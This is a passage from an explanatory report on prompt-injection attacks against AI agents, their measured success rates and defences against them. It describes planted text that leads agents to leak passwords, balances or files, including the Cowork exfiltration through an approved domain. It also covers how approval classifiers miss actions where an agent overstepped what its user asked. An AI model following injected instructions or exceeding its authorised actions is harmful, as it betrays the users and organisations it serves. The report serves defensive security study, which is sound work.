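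Requests from the orchestrator to a sub-agent raise the same problem as compaction summaries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code receives the orchestrator's request as a user message, so a task the user never wanted can look fully authorised to a monitor watching the sub-agent. Auto mode, which uses a model to approve actions in place of the user, checks the task before the orchestrator hands it over, when it can still tell that the orchestrator chose the task.

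A second check runs when the sub-agent finishes, because something the sub-agent read may have hijacked it. This check covers everything the sub-agent did, so it could reveal an action missing from the sub-agent's report. Unlike the first check, which can block the task, the second only adds a warning to the results, and the orchestrator may still act on them.

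## How often attacks succeed in tests

Researchers measure prompt injection by giving an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated office, planting an attacker's text where the agent will read it, and counting how often the attack succeeds. This success rate depends on the tasks, the attacks and the number of tries the attacker gets, as well as on the model. For one OpenAI model from 2026, it was about 4%, 27% and 52% in three different tests.

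### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo, the simulated office that several of the studies above used, dates from 2024 and has become a standard test for agents. Each of its environments has tools and made-up data, such as a mailbox or a list of bank transactions. Testers can insert an attacker's text into gaps in some of the data.

AgentDojo pairs user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as adding an event to a calendar, with injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as obtaining the user's credit card details. In each pair, called a security case, the agent works on the user's request and reads text meant to make it do the attacker's task. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, giving 144 possible pairs. Across all its environments, AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases.

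AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Utility without attack (AgentDojo calls it benign utility) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful as well.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

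Suppose the clerk asks the agent to check the invoice and reply, and the attacker wants the salary file. The table shows how four possible outcomes would count.

| What the agent does | Counts towards utility under attack | Counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the invoice, replies and leaves the salary file alone | Yes | No |
| Checks the invoice, replies and attaches the salary file | No | Yes |
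| Sends the salary file and forgets the invoice | No | Yes |
| Stops at the planted line and does nothing more | No | No |

Because of outcomes like the last one, utility under attack and attack success don't have to add up to 100%. An agent that never did anything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the utility figures. The rate is also "targeted", meaning it counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Planted text that merely confuses the agent lowers utility under attack but doesn't raise the attack success rate.

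### A banking agent in 2025

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, the study of a simulated banking agent mentioned earlier, dates from June 2025 and covers models that are now old. AgentDojo already included some data theft, but only of items such as a security code in an e-mail the agent had received. In the banking study, the researchers tried to steal anything the agent saw while doing its job, including the user's account balance and address.

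The researchers wrote four attacks. One asked for ordinary personal data, one for the user's password, and two for the password along with one or two other details. They ran each attack on 16 banking tasks with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the models and 40% against Llama 4. The attacks also interfered with the user's work, lowering most models' utility by 15 to 50 percentage points.

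The 20% is an average of very different results. The attack that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% of the time against Llama 4. The attack that asked only for the password failed every time against every model except Llama 4. Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with just one of these attacks would have made it look either immune or almost defenceless, depending on the attack.

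Asking for a password together with other data worked better than asking for it alone, but the agent often disclosed only the other data. With one extra detail in the request, only two models disclosed the password, GPT-3.5 Turbo in three of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%). With two extra details, most of the models disclosed it at least occasionally.

The researchers think safety training probably made the models careful with passwords. If so, that training would do little to protect salaries in the accounts office, because a salary looks more like an account balance than a password.

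The researchers also built a larger set of 48 banking tasks, on which attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. Because the tasks were different, the drop from 20% doesn't mean the agents had become safer. Attacks succeeded most often when the user's own request involved extracting data or authorising something, which made the attacker's request look like part of the job. Some defences had cut attack success to zero on the original 16 tasks, but none of the defences supplied with AgentDojo fully prevented leaks on the larger set.

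### Results for 2026 models

The attacks that come with AgentDojo no longer challenge leading models much. As described earlier, Choi and colleagues found that only 0.2% of them worked against an agent running on GPT-5.2. OpenAI also reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September, that it has dropped two of its earlier injection tests because recent models score too close to perfect for the tests to distinguish between them.

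OpenAI now relies on GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the previous generation's results, which OpenAI updated in August. About 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). For Astra, the indirect rate fell to 0.21%.

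TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the odds of a real breach. The Astra figure calls for further caution because OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers of this kind, and that training may not help as much against other kinds.

The security company Gray Swan supplies some of the missing variety by running public contests, which it calls arenas, and collecting the attacks that people submit. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models face such attacks, and from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

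For Astra's test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 arenas. The attacks targeted agents that write code, operate a computer or call other tools, and were meant to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or trigger unauthorised payments. The published figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The Decoder reports results that Anthropic has published on a Gray Swan benchmark of the same name, also for 15 attempts.

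| Model | Who published the figure | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

Comparing models from one company is safer than comparing the two companies. The companies published their figures at different times, perhaps with different selections of attacks, and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. Small gaps probably mean little, since the results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ by 0.2 points even though they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

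The table stops at September 2026 and does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in the model's system card. Attack success rates fell from one generation to the next for both companies in the table, so they are probably lower for newer models, though this is a guess.

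Google is harder to compare with the other two. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents after Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026. Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark, Gray Swan's attack tool and its own browser test. OpenAI used an internal test of connectors for GPT-5.5. Google split its safety reporting for Gemini 3 between a model card and a separate report, and Meta had no system card for a closed model. Shi and colleagues described how Google DeepMind tested Gemini against adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises to suit the defence, but that was in 2025, on much older models.

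The same model can do well in one test and badly in another. Only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model did far worse in a test that OpenAI built to study how agents respond to messages from other agents. OpenAI gave the model a browsing task, no internet connection and a simulated message board. Posts on the board contained instructions to do things such as disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra looked at the board and sometimes engaged with it, but never followed the instructions.

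OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message board test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. But real attackers also revise their text until it works. A company that had seen only the 3.77% result would have had little reason to expect 52%.

### What repeated attempts do to a small number

A supplier with bad intentions can send more than one e-mail. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds at least once in all the remaining cases:

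P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The attacker did worse than 100 independent attempts would have, since these would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success if each had a 0.1% chance.

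Rounding alone may explain the gap. If "roughly 0.1%" is rounded from 0.06%, the formula gives 5.8% after 100 attempts, which is within Anthropic's range.

If the gap is real, the likeliest reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken into an easy scenario, further successes there add nothing to the share of scenarios that have fallen. The hard scenarios may never fall, however often the attacker tries. For m scenarios with success rates p₁ to p_m and an average rate p̄, this always pulls the combined figure down or leaves it unchanged:

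(1/m) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

The two sides are equal when every scenario has the same rate, or when there is only one attempt.

ART is small enough for this to matter a good deal. According to hugobowne, in *Gray Swan*, the version that Anthropic used for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had 19 scenarios. Suppose Opus 4.7 faced the same number, with an average of exactly 0.1% per attempt, and that all the weakness was in a few of them:

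| Weak scenarios out of 19 | Success rate per attempt in each weak one | Share of all scenarios that fall within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.95% | 6.5% |
| 19 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Anthropic's 5–6% lies between the first two rows. The published figures would therefore fit either an agent that was nearly immune in most situations but vulnerable in one or two, or an agent with a slightly lower attack success rate everywhere. A company would want to know which it was, because its own use of the agent might be one of the vulnerable situations.

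Adaptation should instead push the total above 9.5%, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The total was lower, so either the attacker learned little or the differences between scenarios more than cancelled out the learning. The two percentages aren't enough to determine which.

VentureBeat reports February 2026 results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the cumulative success rate would pass 78% by the eighth attempt, but it reached only 78.6% after 200. The gap is too large for rounding to explain, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts apparently failed.

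Safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. A success rate for the model is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what kind of work the agent was doing.

By the same formula, an attacker with a 0.21% chance per attempt, the rate in OpenAI's internal test of Astra, would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 3.1% of the time. The figure for Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%, so the number of attempts explains only part of the difference between the two results. The attacks people wrote for the arenas were probably harder to resist than GPT-Red's.

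Whether attacks succeed independently of each other hardly matters to an attacker who doesn't care which company gets robbed. If a scam email reaches 10,000 accounts agents and succeeds 0.1% of the time on average, the expected number of successes is ten, even if all ten come from companies with the same weakness. A 0.1% success rate may be enough for the attacker to make a living, even though it sounds close to safe to a clerk using one of these agents.

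### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic announced the results of a test of auto mode, the automated approval system in Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which the company did not share with Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

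Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each scenario ran ten times and that the 720 runs were Opus 5's alone. If so, the other two models had 720 runs each.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote afterwards that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison says he would love to believe that, and to be wrong in his prediction that 2026 would bring a security disaster for coding agents. But Anthropic paid for the test, and he wants more independent confirmation.

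A run of zeros still leaves room for a success rate above zero. To find out how much room, one can ask how high the true rate p could be before a clean result in n independent attempts became a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. A handy approximation is 3 divided by n.

| What counts as independent | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | about 0.4% |
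| Only the scenarios | 72 | about 4% |

The first row probably makes auto mode look better than the evidence supports. The ten runs of each scenario used the same planted text, model and job, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the nine repeats added no information, the test would amount to only 72 attacks. They probably added some, since models don't always respond the same way to the same text, so a fair bound for attacks of this type is between 0.4% and 4%.

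Even a 0.4% success rate, the upper bound for 720 independent runs, would be a problem against a patient attacker, because at least one of 100 further attempts would succeed about 34% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, which Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7, would get through 720 independent attempts without a failure about half the time, so the test can't distinguish a rate of zero from one in a thousand. It is still good evidence that auto mode stops most attacks of the kind Trajectory Labs tried.

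The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3% if the scenarios were independent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time, so the two results are consistent.

Trajectory Labs also tested models in Codex, using the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. Testing both products in one evaluation avoids some of the problems of comparing two companies' system cards. But it compares whole products, so a difference between them could come from the model, the harness or the safeguards. Such comparisons also become outdated quickly. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests.

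Both bounds depend on the assumption that future attacks will resemble the 72 scenarios, as random draws from the same collection would. Attackers don't choose at random, and more runs of the same scenarios would shrink the bounds without covering any new kind of attack. Willison doubts, for example, that any version of auto mode could protect a programmer from a malicious third-party software package. On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in most of a handful of runs. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepts that it wasn't a classic prompt injection.

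## Filters, human approval and limits on what an agent can reach

Most products make a hijack less likely by training the model, marking untrusted text, or checking what the agent reads and does. They also limit the harm from a successful hijack by keeping some files, passwords and outside addresses out of the agent's reach.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, from the system message down to the results of tool calls. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this ranking as a rule that narrows down the responses a model may give. It begins with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down from the highest-ranked source:

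B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response is in both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

Here C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, and ∩ means the responses that two sets share. The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

If the IT staff's standing instructions forbid sending salaries outside the company, a supplier's request for the salary file conflicts with them, and the model should ignore it. But if nobody has mentioned salaries, there is no conflict, and the rule, read literally, would allow the agent to check the invoice, reply and attach the file.

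To close that gap, the model also has to give no authority to new instructions in tool results. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) test for this in *IH-Benchmark* and count an unauthorised action as a failure even if the agent could still finish the user's task. Recognising an instruction is difficult. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. The same e-mail can be plain information in one conversation and imply a request to share project details in another.

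OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Each exercise combines a high-ranked instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranked message that attacks it. A second model writes the attack and revises it by testing it on the model in training. A short program then checks whether the response obeyed the high-ranked instruction. A model could score well on many of these exercises by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the researchers included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

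The trained model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to it, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of those attempts still worked. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that the training made the model slightly less useful. The share of chats in which it did better than o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and mathematics results held up.

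Models are still worse at resisting tool results than at resisting users. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations. On average, these followed the system's instructions in 84.6% of conflicts with a user, but followed the user's instructions in only 69.6% of conflicts with a tool result. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring text that changed the facts in their answers. An accounts agent with this weakness might refuse an injected instruction to attach the salary file but still repeat an injected claim that an inflated invoice is within budget.

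### Marking untrusted text

The harness can also change untrusted text to make its origin more obvious to the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines and colleagues (2024) proposed putting markers around the text, inserting markers throughout it, or converting the text to another form. They found that this could significantly reduce attack success while preserving the text's meaning.

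Shi and colleagues tested a version of this marking on e-mail with Gemini, and warned the model in its standing instructions to treat the marked text only as data. Attacks succeeded less often, and the quality of summaries was mostly preserved. But they concluded that the method worked mainly by disrupting the attack's wording, and expected it to do little against some kinds of text. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that the model has become better at telling who wrote what.

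### Filters against determined attackers

A classifier, a model that sorts text or actions into categories, can inspect a tool result before the agent reads it or a tool call before the harness carries it out. Classifiers are attractive because a company can add one without retraining its agent or removing any tools.

Published results for defences against prompt injection can be misleading. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, describes attacks that defeated 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

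### Asking the user first

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when there is something substantial to read. Many have also stopped answering requests one at a time, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off.

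Approval is even harder when the action is sending a message. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that asks before it sends an e-mail. Checking a draft takes little effort on a computer but would be a burden by voice. Even an attentive user could miss data concealed in a reply. Requiring approval only for e-mails to outsiders would prevent leaks to them, but an attacker could still use the assistant to send a colleague a false request.

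### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode leaves approvals to software that Anthropic describes as having two layers. The first checks tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempted hijack, this layer adds a warning to the context, but the agent still sees the text. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but an attack may succeed even when the layer flags it.

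The second layer is a classifier that checks the agent's actions before they happen. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier directly, and withholds the agent's explanations so that a hijacked agent can't argue for a bad action. As a result, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to pay an account, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the account number came from the company's records or from the invoice.

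Many actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing those in the current project. Under the same rules, the agent in the accounts office could open the salary file without a check. The classifier could still stop the leak when the agent tried to send the file.

The classifier works in two stages to save time. A fast stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

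| Test | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 52 in which a real agent overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out allowed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage makes auto mode bearable by reducing false alarms from about one harmless action in 12 to one in 250, but it also makes the classifier miss roughly three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorisation. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

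Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. It also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve in auto mode, such as sending secrets to an outsider. The classifier still has to recognise such an action to block it. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12%.

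When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

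The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

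This is strong evidence that frequent requests make people poor reviewers, but weaker evidence about people with something to lose. The testers were not working on their own projects and wouldn't lose their files or jobs over a wrong approval. The study also didn't test people reviewing a single important action with time to think. Anthropic writes that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

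The study also did not test prompt injection. The researchers swapped in a dangerous command, whereas an attacker would try to make the harmful action look like part of the task. In the 720-attempt test described earlier, Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so the clean result is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

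Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings and may have used auto mode for different work.

All these results concern programming. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. This brings it closer to work like the accounts clerk's, where the dangerous action may be an ordinary-looking payment or reply.

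### Sandboxes, credentials and permissions

Auto mode is still a filter that an attacker can sometimes get past, as Rehberger showed in August. Crosley argues that it is not a security boundary, which has to hold whatever the model decides to do.

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running programs. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only in its workspace, and it blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work within these limits without asking. The safeguard also made the product more convenient, at least for tasks that don't need the network.

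Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The code can access only the folder that the user selects on their computer. The user's login credentials stay outside the virtual machine, so the code can't steal them. The virtual machine instead gets a temporary credential with narrower permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately.

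Isolation also has drawbacks. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and when the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside. Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

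The limits also have to be in place before the agent handles anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it processes the project's settings.

Narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. The clerk's agent could have its own account, with permission to read the budget but not the salary file, and to prepare payments but not release them. The clerk would then have to release payments by hand and use a different agent for the payroll.

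### The files that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork also limits outgoing traffic to an allowlist of domains. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could still steal files. The agent followed instructions planted in a file in the user's workspace folder, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's own file service, into an account that the attacker controlled.

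The software that checked outgoing traffic correctly allowed a request to Anthropic's domain, since Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic. Nothing broke out of the virtual machine, but the domain offered other functions besides the one Cowork needed.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. Approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. For example, approving Anthropic's own domain had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

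Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second check, inside the virtual machine, that passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that session's credential. The check has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. Anthropic also noticed that the part that failed was one it had built itself, while its standard isolation software had worked.

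Other allowlists have had the same weakness. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a November 2025 report that the default allowlist in Google's Antigravity contained a site where anyone can record incoming requests. An accounts office that approves a file-sharing service for one supplier may also be approving every other account on that service. The office can limit the entry to particular accounts and functions, but someone then has to update the list as suppliers and services change.

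### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that closes many outbound channels at once. OpenAI launched it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls its restrictions deterministic, meaning they don't depend on a model's judgement. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

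| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies only, which may be old or missing |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Off |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Outside apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
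| Outside apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

A request for a saved copy stays within OpenAI's network, so its web address can't carry private data to an attacker's server.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop instructions planted in a saved page or an uploaded file from reaching ChatGPT, and they can still cause a wrong answer. Apps in managed workspaces can also reopen an outbound channel. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an app's write actions unless they are sure that outsiders can't see the result, which would cover public code proposals and support tickets. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

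With agent mode off, the clerk could still upload the invoice and the budget, ask ChatGPT for a draft and send the reply by hand. This would be slower, but the clerk would have one message to check instead of dozens of permission requests.

OpenAI says most people don't need Lockdown Mode. Willison praised it for removing a part of the lethal trifecta without relying on a model, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

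### Whether layers are enough

Willison wrote in September 2025 that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He concluded that the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove one of the trifecta's three capabilities, and that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

Anthropic agrees that defences in the model will never be completely effective, and advises designers to build the boundaries first. It disagrees with Willison mainly about agents whose work requires access too wide for tight boundaries. For these agents, Anthropic relies more on the model and on auto mode. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

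Anthropic's argument for layers depends on how often they fail together. For three layers:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × P(third fails, given that both failed)

If three layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If an attack that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other two, one in 40 gets through.

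The study of paid testers shows such overlap. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Auto mode's two layers may share fewer failures, because the first reads the incoming text and the second never sees it. Network limits should share fewer still, since a blocked connection stays blocked however persuasive the text is. This supports Anthropic's advice to combine different kinds of defence and Willison's preference for limits that no model can waive.

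### The Rule of Two in practice

Meta's Agents Rule of Two turns this preference into a limit. Without human approval, an agent may combine only two of three abilities, which are processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or data, and changing things or communicating externally. Meta's main example is an e-mail assistant that has all three. A designer could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it where it can't reach sensitive data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

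None of these suits the clerk very well, since the task needs all three properties. Accepting mail only from trusted senders would shut out new suppliers and would fail if an attacker took over a trusted supplier's mailbox. Restricting recipients wouldn't help if the supplier was the attacker, so the clerk would have to check each reply.

Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits research that ends in a private report, but not a task that ends with a message to an outsider.

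Meta's rule requires human approval or another reliable check if an agent needs all three properties at once. Meta published the rule in October 2025, before Anthropic's study, and warned even then that a user might confirm a request blindly. The rule is more convincing for an agent that asks for approval twice a day than for one that asks every minute.

Willison welcomed the rule but later updated *New prompt injection papers* to object that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things isn't safe just because it has no private data. For example, if an agent reads customers' comments and edits a public help page, a fraudster could write a comment that makes it publish the fraudster's telephone number.

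### Six ways to build a less flexible agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they propose agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do | Cost in usefulness |
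|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little, through the results | The agent can do only what its developers foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls | The agent can't add a step in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misclassified | The task has to divide into small, separate questions |
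| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Supply false or harmful content | The model with tools can't respond to details it can't see |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the data | Change the data passing through the program | The program has to anticipate what the data will require |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal | The answer can't draw on details of the request |

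How much usefulness an agent loses by planning its steps in advance depends heavily on its job. An agent that answers questions from a database loses a good deal if it can't run another search based on its first results. An e-mail assistant loses less, because a stranger's message should seldom determine which steps it takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore expect that planning in advance would not make an e-mail assistant less useful for most tasks.

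The clerk's agent could commit to a plan of reading the invoice e-mail, reading the budget and sending one reply to the supplier. A planted line could not make it open the salary file or order a payment, since neither is in the plan. The planted line could still affect the wording of the reply, which the model writes with the budget in its context. The dual LLM design has the same weakness if the model that reads the invoice also sees the budget and drafts the reply. The clerk can read the draft before it goes out, or the software can track which information comes from the budget and whether the supplier may see it.

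## Tracking where data came from and who may see it

An agent that fixes its steps in advance can still copy a figure from the budget into its reply to the supplier. Software outside the model can catch this if every piece of data is labelled with who may read it and whether an outsider could have written it. The software checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. Security researchers call this information-flow control and usually trace it to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which Dorothy Denning published in 1976. The check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording in an e-mail doesn't help the attacker get past it.

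### Labels and two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels with two parts: the set of people who may read an item, and a mark that makes it trusted or untrusted. When the agent makes something new out of two items, the software combines their labels:

(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

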